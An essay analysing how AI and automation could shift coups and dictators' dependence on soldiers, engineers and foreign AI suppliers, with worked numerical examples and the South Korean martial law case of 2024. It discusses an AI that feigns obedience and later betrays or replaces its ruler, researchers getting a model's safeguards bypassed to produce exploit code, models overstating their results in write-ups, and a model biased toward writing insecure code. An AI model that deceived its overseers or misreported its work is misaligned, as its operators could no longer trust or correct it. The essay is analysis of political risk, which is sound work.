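His argument is strongest for a ruler who gets all his information from one source. The Roman emperor Tiberius spent his last years on Capri, while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the news that reached him from Rome. The historian Josephus reports that Tiberius learned of Sejanus's plot from his sister-in-law Antonia, who sent him a letter by her most trusted slave. A dictator with several independent AI advisers and a few human ones would have some chance of getting a similar warning. A democracy would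 lose part of its protection if Congress, the courts and the newspapers all relied on the same AI.

The argument also assumes an AI capable of manipulating people. A drone that can only recognise faces and follow a patrol route cannot control its owner. A ruler could therefore keep his machines simple, but simple machines need more human supervisors and do less of the work. He would again face the trade-off between loyalty and competence, since the AI most able to replace his officers would also be the most dangerous to him.

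Davidson and colleagues point out that none of this prevents a coup from succeeding first. An AI that only appeared obedient would have good reason to serve the plotter faithfully during the coup, since success would put it in charge of an army, and the plotter would see nothing wrong.

Fear of later betrayal would deter a coup plotter only if it were strong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that his present position is worth 4, a successful coup 10, and failure or betrayal nothing. If AI gave him an 80 per cent chance of success, he would gain on average as long as he thought the risk of later betrayal was below 50 per cent. A secure dictator may therefore heed Harari's warning and keep AI at a distance, but an ambitious man with much less to lose could reasonably ignore it.

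### Who would gain if the machines failed

An error that left the ruler's robots idle could help the people living under him, if they were ready to act before engineers repaired it and he had no human forces left to send. An error could just as easily make the robots fire on a crowd that he had wanted them to leave alone.

A secret loyalty would mostly replace one ruler with another. The new ruler would still have the surveillance system and the armed machines, and would need no more support from other people than the old one did. An officer who took control this way might want to hold elections, but nobody could make him do so. An intruder who switched the machines off would do the public more good than one who kept them running, but a foreign state that captured the army might prefer to use it.

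An AI with aims of its own could be the worst outcome. Even a cruel dictator eventually dies, and while he lives he needs food, clean air and a country where people can live. An AI that took his place might have none of these limits.

When human guards stop obeying a ruler, power usually passes to a larger number of people who have to bargain with one another, because the guards live in the country, have relatives there, and each control only their own weapon. But whoever gains control of a ruler's machines gets the same power undivided.

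The risk that machines might be disloyal could benefit the public most before any machine disobeyed. A ruler who took that risk seriously would keep human guards beside his robots and require several people's consent for the most important orders, so he would depend on those people. Better methods of detecting hidden loyalties would weaken this protection. A democracy needs such methods to make sure that its army has no secret commander, but a dictator could use them to decide that he no longer needed his human guards.

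## Dependence on engineers and AI suppliers

A ruler who replaced his human guards with machines would still need people who understood the machines. If those people could stop the machines, he would have to pay and fear them, and the claim that a handful of people could hold a state alone would fail. In autumn 2026 the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that dictators who automate their regimes will end up in this position.

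### The digital praetorians

Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that AI seems to let autocrats escape the loyalty-competence trade-off in two ways, by watching their subordinates more closely and by replacing them.

Software can detect changes in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants who have interests of their own. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored resisted, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats will use such tools to root out officials who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate. The Chinese case suggests that officials can resist the tools as long as the state still needs those officials.

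Replacing staff with AI would remove that obstacle. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist and need no salary or insurance. Gunitsky adds that they will never carry an anti-war sign onto a live news programme, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian television in 2022.

AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler usually cannot judge that work. Gunitsky and Schneier conclude that he would replace a large, unreliable staff with a much smaller one that he understands even less. They call these technicians "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors and came to choose them. The guard deserted Nero for a rival in 68, and in 193 it sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus.

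Comparing engineers to the Praetorian Guard makes them look both stronger and weaker than they would be. The guardsmen had swords and stood next to the emperor, whereas a technician can seize a palace only if he controls armed machines. But the guardsmen were easier to replace. Julianus lasted about nine weeks as emperor. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the frontier legions, dismissed the guard and filled it with his own soldiers. Any good legionary could serve as a guardsman, while a ruler cannot quickly find people who know how his surveillance system works.

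### What a technician could hide

The engineers who run a surveillance system help decide which threats it reports, how it presents them to the ruler, and whom the police arrest. Gunitsky and Schneier think the engineers could use this power "without anyone in the palace noticing".

An engineer who sympathised with a plot could help hide it by raising the score at which the system flags someone as a threat. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that every predictive system needs such a threshold. A low one catches many innocent people, and a high one misses real threats. Suppose a system scores 100,000 officers and officials, 100 of whom are plotting. With a low threshold it flags 90 plotters and 5 per cent of everyone else, about 5,100 people in all. With a higher threshold it flags 60 plotters and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, about 560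 people. The engineer could recommend the higher threshold and truthfully say that it would spare the police about 4,500 pointless investigations. It would also hide 30 more plotters, and the ruler would not find out whom the system had missed until they moved against him.

Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could simply delay the ruler's warnings. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow, and President Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier expect future rulers to get such warnings from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera pictures. The engineers could make the alerts arrive a few hours late or make the recognition system fail. Prigozhin's men came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow in a single day, so a few hours would matter.

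A ruler could defend himself against both tricks. He could require two people to approve every change, keep the raw data, and have a second team analyze it separately. He could then see that the two teams had produced different lists of suspects without understanding the software, although he might not know which list to believe. Delaying an alert would work only if no other source warned the ruler, so engineers on several systems might have to conspire, and any of them could talk. Gunitsky and Schneier's warning therefore applies best to a ruler with one small technical team. A second team makes him safer, but it also gives more people access to the systems.

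### Russia's concessions to its IT workers

Gunitsky's evidence that regimes already feel this dependence comes mainly from Russia, where IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The government let them postpone military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from tax, rather than threatening them. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers got waivers. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to keep the whole pool of talent, because it cannot know in advance which few engineers it will need and cannot train others quickly.

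Putin signed the first of the concessions on 2 March, six days after the invasion began. The Defence Ministry's list of mobilisation waivers in September also covered staff in telecommunications, banking and the larger news media. Russia was trying to keep a modern economy running while foreign companies and their software left the country, so the concessions don't show that it feared the people who ran its surveillance.

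The IT workers in the Russian case also had only limited power. Because they could emigrate, they could bargain for money and safety, much like the supporters whom a ruler pays in selectorate theory. But they got no say over the war, and nothing in Gunitsky's account suggests that they tried to stop the ruler from using force.

### When the supplier is abroad

The *Foreign Affairs* article assumed that a regime's technicians would be its own citizens. Gunitsky has since pointed out that most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. His example is the United Arab Emirates, whose government wants AI agents to take over half of its federal operations within two years. The country's largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

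The American companies will not control everything there. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said that G42, an Emirati company, would build it. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. So the ruling family could send soldiers to the building, but they could not make the next version of a model, and OpenAI and Oracle have to obey American law.

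In June 2026, every customer in the world lost access to two AI models because of American law. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

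After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export-control order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that citizens of allied countries were not exempt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

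Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who was messaging Fable about once a minute that evening, received his last reply just before 9.58 p.m. Eastern time. The model was unavailable at 9.59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Anthropic complied but disagreed in public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations have Mythos back. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The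 Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. One of them gives the government earlier access to new models for testing.

A foreign ruler whose police relied on Fable would have lost it within an evening, over a dispute that had nothing to do with him, and waited almost three weeks to get it back. He could still have used Anthropic's other models, which the order left running. The error message Willison received told him to use one of them. But Washington could cut off a particular government much more thoroughly. A shutdown within five hours could also disrupt a coup in progress, if the plotters' AI runs on the supplier's computers and officials in Washington act at once.

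Cutting off access to a model has much less effect on software that a regime runs on its own computers. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*, quotes a summary of the misuse cases Anthropic had detected by September. In some of the surveillance and repression cases, the systems kept working locally after their operators lost access to the model. Once a model has written the software and compiled files on dissidents, the police can keep using both without it.

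Gunitsky admits that renting from foreigners also has an old attraction, which is that they are poorly placed to take power themselves. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, foreign soldiers with no following in the country, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts. An American AI company could not make itself ruler of the Emirates, but it could help a rival member of the ruling family or withdraw its services if Washington told it to.

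### Could AI maintain itself?

Davidson and colleagues would reply that AI will eventually do the engineers' work too. In their scenario, the fictional Dr Reeves replaces his researchers before he takes power. Gunitsky himself spoke in the summer of 2026 to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves.

In mid-2026 at least one leading developer still depended on people for important work on its models. In the month before Fable's release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It probably would not have done this if its own AI could have done the job alone. Anthropic's account does not give AI's share of the work, so it does not show how fast the engineers' share is shrinking.

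Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports a test of whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also overstated their results in their write-ups. A ruler who had dismissed his engineers could not detect such overstatements the way Epoch AI's researchers could.

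Building better AI is harder than keeping an existing system running. A ruler who only wanted to control his own population might manage for years with an old model, as long as somebody replaced broken chips, closed security holes and restored the system after a crash. AI will probably take over much of that maintenance before it takes over research.

Engineers could stay powerful even if they did only a tiny share of the work, as long as that share was essential and nobody else could do it. Suppose an automated force has 1,000 serious faults a year, each of which would cripple it until fixed, and AI can repair all but a share h of them. If the engineers walk out and the ruler needs T years to replace them, he can expect 1,000 × h × T faults that nobody can fix.

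| Share of faults that need a human | Unfixable faults if replacing the engineers takes six months | If it takes one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.02 |

If replacing the engineers takes six months, they keep their leverage until AI can repair about 998 of every 1,000 faults. Even at that rate, the ruler can expect one crippling fault before the replacements are ready. A trained reserve that can start within a week lowers the threshold to about 95 in 100. These estimates assume 1,000 faults a year, which is an invented figure, but halving it would only double the share of repairs that he could leave to humans. A reserve therefore reduces his dependence on his current engineers as much as a large improvement in AI would, though he has to trust the reserve as well.

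### Owning, renting or downloading

How exposed a ruler is to engineers and suppliers depends on where his AI comes from.

A ruler who owned a leading developer would be safe from foreign cut-offs but would depend on the people who build its models. Hardly any head of state owns one. Gunitsky notes that even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the most advanced models, not the party or state agencies. A president could seize a developer's offices and models in a day, but he could not make the staff do good work. He could threaten them, and in a dictatorship he could stop them from leaving, but he would struggle to tell whether a project was late because it was difficult or because the engineers were stalling. The head of the company would understand the work better and would be the first to have AI that could replace his staff, so the engineers would lose their leverage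 over him sooner than over a president.

A ruler who rents AI from a foreign company needs few engineers of his own, since the supplier's staff do most of the work, but the company and its government can cut off his access. He could reduce that power by renting from both American and Chinese suppliers, but each would then have some access to his state's data. Using AI for maintenance would not make him less dependent, because the supplier can withdraw that AI too.

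Anyone can download open models and run them on their own computers, so no supplier can switch them off. Open models also reduce engineers' power, because far more people can run and adapt an existing model than can build a leading one, which makes any particular team easier to replace. Gunitsky and Schneier's argument is weakest for open models. Using them means accepting weaker AI, although Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open models, did as well as Fable on the task in Amazon's report.

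A downloaded model can still favour its makers. Schneier cites tests of the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder by Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behaviour from models. The model was 19 per cent more likely to write an app with a security hole for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Hirundo sells the remedy, so it has an interest in finding the problem. It reports that the differences disappeared after it altered the model, but a ruler would need capable engineers to notice such a problem and fix it.

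A ruler who relied on AI would also need chips, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since 2022. Losing access to new chips would weaken him slowly. If 5 per cent of his chips failed each year and he could buy no more, about 77 per cent would still be working after five years.

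## The period when a ruler still needs human cooperation

A ruler who replaces his enforcers with machines cannot skip the transition period, when he still needs many of those people. Engineers and chip supplies become his main worry only once machines have replaced most of the enforcers. Suppose a state has 200,000 soldiers and police, each machine fills one post, and factories deliver 40,000 machines a year. The change then takes five years. After two years, 120,000 armed people are working beside 80,000 machines of the kind that will replace them, and some of those people guard the depots where new machines arrive.

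### Who can still say no

At first, machines only scout, sort intercepted messages and suggest plans, while people still drive the vehicles and make the arrests. Most armies are at this stage now, and even Ukraine's ground robots usually have a human driver. Later, machines replace some units, perhaps the palace guard or the troops on a quiet border. Eventually they can defeat the remaining human forces.

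| Stage | What the ruler can do with machines | Who can still stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Machines assist | Watch people, plan operations, scout | Almost everyone who could before, from generals to clerks |
| Machines replace some units | Guard a palace, close a bridge, threaten a crowd | Commanders of the remaining human units, if enough of them act together, and the machines' operators |
| Machines can defeat the remaining human forces | Win a battle against his own army | Operators, engineers and suppliers, and the police wherever he still needs them for arrests |

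The last stage can begin long before machines outnumber people. In the example above, 120,000 soldiers would probably beat 80,000 simple machines if they all fought. If most of the soldiers stayed in barracks, 5,000 machines in the capital might be enough to win. Even after winning, the ruler would still depend on people, because his machines may be able to destroy a mutinous regiment years before they can search a flat.

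### Why officers might act early

Suppose a general's post is worth 4 to him, a successful coup 10 and a failed one nothing. If a plot has a 35 per cent chance of success, joining it is worth 3.5 and he stays loyal. Then he learns that machines will take over his division in two years, which cuts the value of his post to 1. The plot is no more likely to succeed, but he now gains by joining it. He also has reason to hurry, because a coup will be worth only 1 to him if the machines reduce its chances to 10 per cent by next year.

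The ruler could offer the general a pension worth more than 3.5. But once the machines can defeat the army, nobody can make the ruler pay it, and the general knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

A careful ruler would therefore automate slowly and say little about it. If he replaces one division a year and tells the other commanders that he cannot do without them, most officers lose nothing at first, and those who do lose out cannot sound out their colleagues without risking being reported to the secret police. Public announcements remove this advantage. Gunitsky notes that Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". Every official in Russia could infer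 that their job was at risk, although most of them are unarmed and so less able to resist than military officers.

### Coups as coordination problems

Officers who want to move against a ruler need to believe that others will join them. Singh's *Seizing Power* says that in a coup each officer backs the side he expects to win. If that is right, a regime that most officers dislike can last for years because each thinks the rest would defend it.

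Plotters therefore try to shape what officers expect each other to do. Davidson, retelling Singh's argument in the AXRP interview, describes a meeting at which the plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has already agreed. In fact, some have agreed, some have been vague, and some are hearing of the plot for the first time. When nobody objects, each concludes that the others are on board. The claim has to be believable. Officers may accept that the senior generals support the coup, but not that the whole country has always wanted it.

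Automating a few military units could be enough to stop a coup, depending on which units they are. Suppose ten brigades are stationed around a capital, and brigade A starts a coup. B will join once it sees one brigade move, C once it sees two, and so on up to J, which waits for nine. All ten end up taking part. If the ruler has replaced B with machines that obey only him, C sees only one brigade move and stays where it is, and the coup fails. If he has replaced J instead, the machines face nine brigades alone. A ruler who knew which commanders were quickest to change sides would automate their units first.

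The same arithmetic applies to a ruler who wants to carry out a coup himself. If two automated brigades moved at the same moment, C would join them and the rest would follow. The machines would have to start without hesitating, but they would not have to be able to beat eight human brigades. The middle stage is therefore dangerous for everybody, because officers have a reason to strike early and the ruler has a force that might let him win before they do.

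### Guards and counterweights

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and many have concluded that foreign threats make coups more likely because such threats force rulers to strengthen their armies. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev disputed this in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), pointing out that an officer who seizes power also inherits the country's enemies.

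An outside threat can keep a general loyal. Suppose his post is worth 4 to him, ruling would be worth 10, and a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success. In peacetime the coup is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it tempts him. If a strong neighbour threatens to invade, a united army would hold it off nine times in ten, but an army that had just fought itself would do so only five times in ten. Loyalty is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the coup 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, so he stays loyal. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the risk of a coup comes from the ruler and his generals disagreeing about the size of the threat. A ruler who overestimates it trusts his generals too much, because they know they could take over without losing the country.

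Automation could remove this restraint. If machines defend the border whoever is in power, the country might hold off the neighbour nine times in ten even after a coup, which makes the coup worth 5.4. If the machines obey only the present ruler, a coup would leave the general with an undefended border, so he has even more reason to wait. Machines that are personally loyal to the ruler therefore protect him during the transition, and this is the arrangement Davidson and colleagues most want to prevent.

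Rulers have long tried to prevent coups by counterbalancing, which means setting up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the army's chain of command, so that no plotter can count on every armed unit. Erica De Bruin used data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. But creating a new force can provoke a coup attempt because regular officers resent it, and when rival forces resist a coup, the fighting can escalate into civil war. The officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, in 1966 complained that his guard regiment was treated better than the regular army.

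De Bruin's findings matter here because an automated guard is a new counterweight to the army. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers attempt a coup in 4 per cent of years and half the attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year. A new guard cuts the chance of success to a quarter but raises the chance of an attempt to 12 per cent in its first year, after which it returns to 4 per cent. The ruler's risk is then 3 per cent in the first year and 1 per cent in each later year, and his cumulative risk is lower than without the guard from the third year. If he automates another unit every year, however, he may face the 3 per cent risk every year. Over five years his chance of falling would be about 14 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if he had left the army alone.

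Plotters have often telephoned human guards and persuaded them to stand aside. They cannot do this with a robot guard, but they can still telephone the people who operate it.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol tried an executive coup with almost no automation, and the events of that night show where he needed people. He declared martial law on television at 10.23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, the country's first such declaration since 1980, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. His opponents controlled the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a majority vote of its 300 members, so Yoon had to keep attendance below 151.

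Yoon consulted hardly anyone before declaring martial law. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, and several later testified that he only told them what he had decided. Nine others heard too late or not at all.

From about 11 p.m. crowds gathered outside the Assembly as police arrived by bus and troops by helicopter. Newsday describes protesters surrounding an armoured vehicle and refusing to let it pass. Police and soldiers blocked the way in, so some lawmakers climbed over the walls. At 12.24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building, according to The Korea Times (2024). Lawmakers' aides and Assembly staff piled furniture in the corridors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Some soldiers went round and broke in through the offices of the president's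 party.

The soldiers did not clear the chamber in time. At 1.02 a.m., 38 minutes after the break-in, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers would have had to remove 40 of them to prevent this. They began to withdraw soon after the vote, according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*, but Yoon did not agree to lift martial law until 4.29 a.m.

The troops were heavily armed, but nobody died. Courts have since given two explanations. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It found that he had tried to limit the use of force and had not planned very carefully (News1, 2026). The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders only half-heartedly. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had told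 him by telephone to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denies. A colonel in the capital's defence command said he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

Both explanations are probably partly right. They matter differently for machines, because obedient robots would have copied the president's caution but not the colonel's.

Yoon also used the presidential security service to resist arrest. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and investigators applied for an arrest warrant on 30 December, but they did not take him into custody until 15 January. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly for resisting arrest.

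On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison for sending drones over the North Korean capital, Pyongyang, in the months before the declaration. The court found that he wanted to create conditions that would justify martial law, according to the news agency Newsis (2026). If McMahon and Slantchev are right, a real North Korean threat would also have made his officers more loyal. Using drones let him avoid risking pilots, but he still needed a drone command to fly them. Its officers went along with the operation, and its former commander received a suspended sentence.

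Courts have punished cooperation heavily. At first instance the defence minister received 30 years in prison, the national police chief 12, Seoul's police chief 10 and the head of the Assembly's guards three. Most of those convicted over the insurrection have appealed, and the ruling on Yoon's life sentence is due on 26 January 2027. Not every conviction has been upheld. In November 2026 the Supreme Court sent the former prime minister's case back to a lower court because prosecutors must strictly prove, for each act, that he meant to subvert the constitution. Even so, an officer who gets a similar order in future will know he could go to prison for obeying it, a risk that would not deter a robot.

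### What machines could have done that night

| Step | What happened | What machines could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Winning over the cabinet | Yoon bypassed it | Nothing, since he did not ask for its support |
| Sealing the compound | Lawmakers climbed the walls | Drones could have spotted every climber, but stopping one without shooting still takes people |
| Reaching the chamber | Furniture and fire extinguishers slowed the soldiers | Current robots would have done worse, unless they opened fire |
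| Arresting party leaders | The leaders stayed free | Software could have located them, but people would have had to seize them |
| Holding the building after the vote | The soldiers left | Robots could have stayed until the president recalled them |

Today's machines would have helped Yoon most after the vote. Between 1.03 and 4.29 a.m. he no longer controlled the Assembly building but had not yet given in. Armed robots at the doors would have kept it under his control for those three and a half hours, giving him time to find another unit willing to make arrests. They could also have guarded his residence in January, forcing the investigators to either fight a gun battle or leave.

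Robots would have been least useful to him in the corridors. A soldier can push past a barricade and carry a struggling lawmaker outside, but a drone with a warhead can only kill or threaten to. A president with only armed drones would have had to choose between failure and a massacre, and a court found that this president was trying to avoid bloodshed. Other plotters might be willing to kill. Machines that could hold people without injuring them would remove the choice, so they would be more useful for this kind of coup than better weapons.

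### Seeing and enforcing

The lawmakers in Seoul were all in one room, so finding them didn't require AI, but Yoon lacked people willing to go in and get them. Jie (Jason) Lian, a research fellow at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, makes a general argument of this kind in "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem" (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He writes that AI lets autocrats see far more than before, but they still rely on coercion, and their henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

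Better surveillance can even increase the number of enforcers a ruler needs. In the earlier example of software that scored 100,000 officers and officials for signs of plotting, a low threshold flagged about 5,100 people and a higher one about 560. If each arrest takes four police officers one day, a squad of 1,000 needs about 20 days to work through the longer list and just over two for the shorter one. About 5,000 people on the longer list are innocent, and the police will know some of them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Lian also co-wrote, warns that sweeping up innocent people provokes a backlash.

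Maria Nagawa's article in the same issue, *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is in effect a reply to Lian, though she does not present it as one. She argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI can merge records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. This would make the henchmen who shirk in Lian's account the easiest people to catch.

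Whether Nagawa's fear comes true depends partly on how many officials resist at once. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 officials and enough trusted investigators to punish 500 a year. If 200 officials stall, he can punish them all. If 4,000 stall, each has only a one in eight chance of being punished that year, and some of the investigators may be stalling too. Monitoring therefore works better against scattered refusal than against widespread refusal, so each official's choice again depends on what he expects the others to do.

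Punishing an official is also easier to automate than arresting a dissident. Software can cancel his passwords, stop his salary and reassign his files within a minute, without sending anyone to his door. Lian's last mile is therefore much shorter inside an office, and it is longest for soldiers, who still have their weapons after losing their passwords.

China's Zero Trust anti-corruption system is the best-known test of such monitoring, and officials successfully resisted it. Gunitsky suggests that it probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the trial covered only 30 counties and cities and that most of the officials it caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Other officials decided whether to act on the system's findings and whether to keep it running.

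This gives Lian limited support. Corruption was common enough that many officials had reason to fear the system. Software that flagged only a few disloyal officials might have wide support among the rest. The local governments were also only dropping a trial, and no national leader was relying on it to survive. A ruler who believed his life depended on such monitoring would push for it much harder.

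Officials can use AI too. Molly Roberts, a political scientist interviewed in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, recalls that people expected social media to help democracy, but it ended up helping both organisers and repressive governments. She expects AI to be similar. An officer with a private AI adviser might get better advice on whom to trust, as long as the adviser does not pass information to the ruler.

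### Whether automation shortens the danger

If a ruler has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each year of the transition, he has a 23 per cent chance of losing it during a five-year transition. A one-year transition would cut that to 5 per cent if the yearly risk stayed the same, but the risk would probably rise, because replacing an army in a year would alarm every officer at once. Hurrying helps him only if his risk in that single year stays below 23 per cent.

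AI could shorten the period when a ruler needs human cooperation in ways that officers would find hard to see. Developers can copy new software to every machine overnight, so drones that needed one operator each on Monday might need one for every fifty on Tuesday, even though the number of drones was the same. Building more drones in factories takes longer, and an army can see them arrive.

Other effects work the opposite way. A ruler with better AI may be tempted to start early, while the machines are still clumsy, and then has to wait for the rest. Under the staffing formula, the few tasks that machines cannot do also keep a large human staff in place. The most likely result is that the army loses its ability to overthrow the ruler sooner, but he still needs police officers, clerks and technicians for a long time.

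### Automation that nobody resists

All this assumes that officers recognize that automation could take away the army's ability to refuse orders. They may not, because a government at war has good reasons to automate that are unrelated to preventing coups. Ukrainian units, for example, have welcomed robots that take over deadly supply runs. Because each purchase is meant to counter a foreign enemy, the army can lose its ability to refuse without anyone proposing it. If jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, commanders may let the drones attack without confirmation, and that rule may stay in place after the war.

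Davidson said in the AXRP interview that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president could hardly get their help with a coup. But he thinks current law might allow the military to program robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief's instructions. If so, a lawful decision to buy such robots could remove the protection that soldiers now provide.

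Real emergencies are more dangerous than invented ones because people are more likely to cooperate with the ruler. Yoon said he was acting against "anti-state forces", but the lawmakers, the crowd and apparently many of his own soldiers did not believe him. If North Korea had been shelling Seoul, far fewer people would have blocked an armoured vehicle.

An army that automates for war usually controls its own machines. Officers write the requirements, run the exercises and hold the command credentials, so competition between states may take away privates' power to refuse orders while preserving or even increasing that of generals. A president would still have to take those credentials from the generals, who would notice.

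The ruler and his officers might not know when the machines have become strong enough to defeat the human forces. A ruler who overestimates the machines could start a coup that his human forces defeat, and officers who overestimate them could give up while they could still stop him. An army could find out by holding a yearly exercise in which its human units try to retake the capital from its machines. The ruler would probably see the results too, and could use them to decide when to act.

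## Power struggles within a tiny ruling group

Once a ruler's machines can defeat his own army, he has little to fear from ordinary officers. He may still have partners, such as the general who handed over the command credentials or the company head who supplied the machines. A tiny group can hold a state only if its members stay united, and dictators' partners have often failed to do so.

### How dictators fall

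About two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, according to data that the political scientist Milan Svolik compiled for *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Of the 303 whose fall he could classify, regime insiders overthrew 205 (68 per cent) and popular uprisings overthrew 32. If we leave out foreign interventions, coups by members of the elite account for about 71 per cent of irregular changes of autocrat in Svolik's data and 75 per cent in Archigos, a separate dataset of national leaders from 1875 to 2004.

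Many of these insiders were officers who used their soldiers to take power, so the figures are weak evidence of how often three or four equal partners turn on one another. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) names a palace coup and the breakdown of the supporting coalition as the two internal threats to a dictator. An automated force would make both much harder for people without access to it, but the few with access could still attempt either.

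Svolik traces the problem to the fact that no court in a dictatorship can make the leaders keep their promises. A ruler's promise to share power therefore holds only while his allies could overthrow him for breaking it. Suppose a revolt would be worth 10 to an ally if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and it has a 40% chance of success. The ruler then has to leave him a share worth 4. If the ruler gains control of more troops and the chance falls to 20%, he can cut the share to 2 without giving the ally a reason to revolt.

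A ruler has an incentive to gather power in small steps that his allies cannot easily see. Each step weakens the threat they pose to him, until it disappears. Regular meetings of a party committee or military council slow this down because allies learn earlier what he is doing. A failed coup tends to speed it up because it gives him a motive and an excuse to remove people.

### A model of who expels whom

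In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled which ruling groups can last when nobody can enforce a promise. In the simplest version, each member has a certain strength, and any part of the group with more than half the total strength can expel the rest. The survivors then face the same situation again, so before joining an expulsion each member has to consider who would be expelled next.

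A ruling group might consist of a spy chief with strength 3, a minister with 4 and a general with 5. None of them has a majority of the total 12, but any two do and could expel the third. If the minister and the general expelled the spy chief, the general would have 5 of the remaining 9 and could then expel the minister, so the minister refuses to take part. In each of the other two pairs, the weaker member refuses for the same reason, so the three stay together even if they detest one another.

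If the general's strength is 8, he has more than half of the total of 15. He expels the other two and rules alone.

Now add a company head with strength 6 to the original trio. The total rises to 18, and an expulsion takes more than 9.

| Who stays | Combined strength | Can they expel the rest? | Would they last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister and general | 9 | No, they have exactly half | No |
| Minister and company head | 10 | Yes | No, the company head would expel the minister |
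| General and company head | 11 | Yes | No, the company head would expel the general |
| Spy chief, minister and general | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Spy chief, minister and company head | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Spy chief, general and company head | 14 | Yes | Yes |
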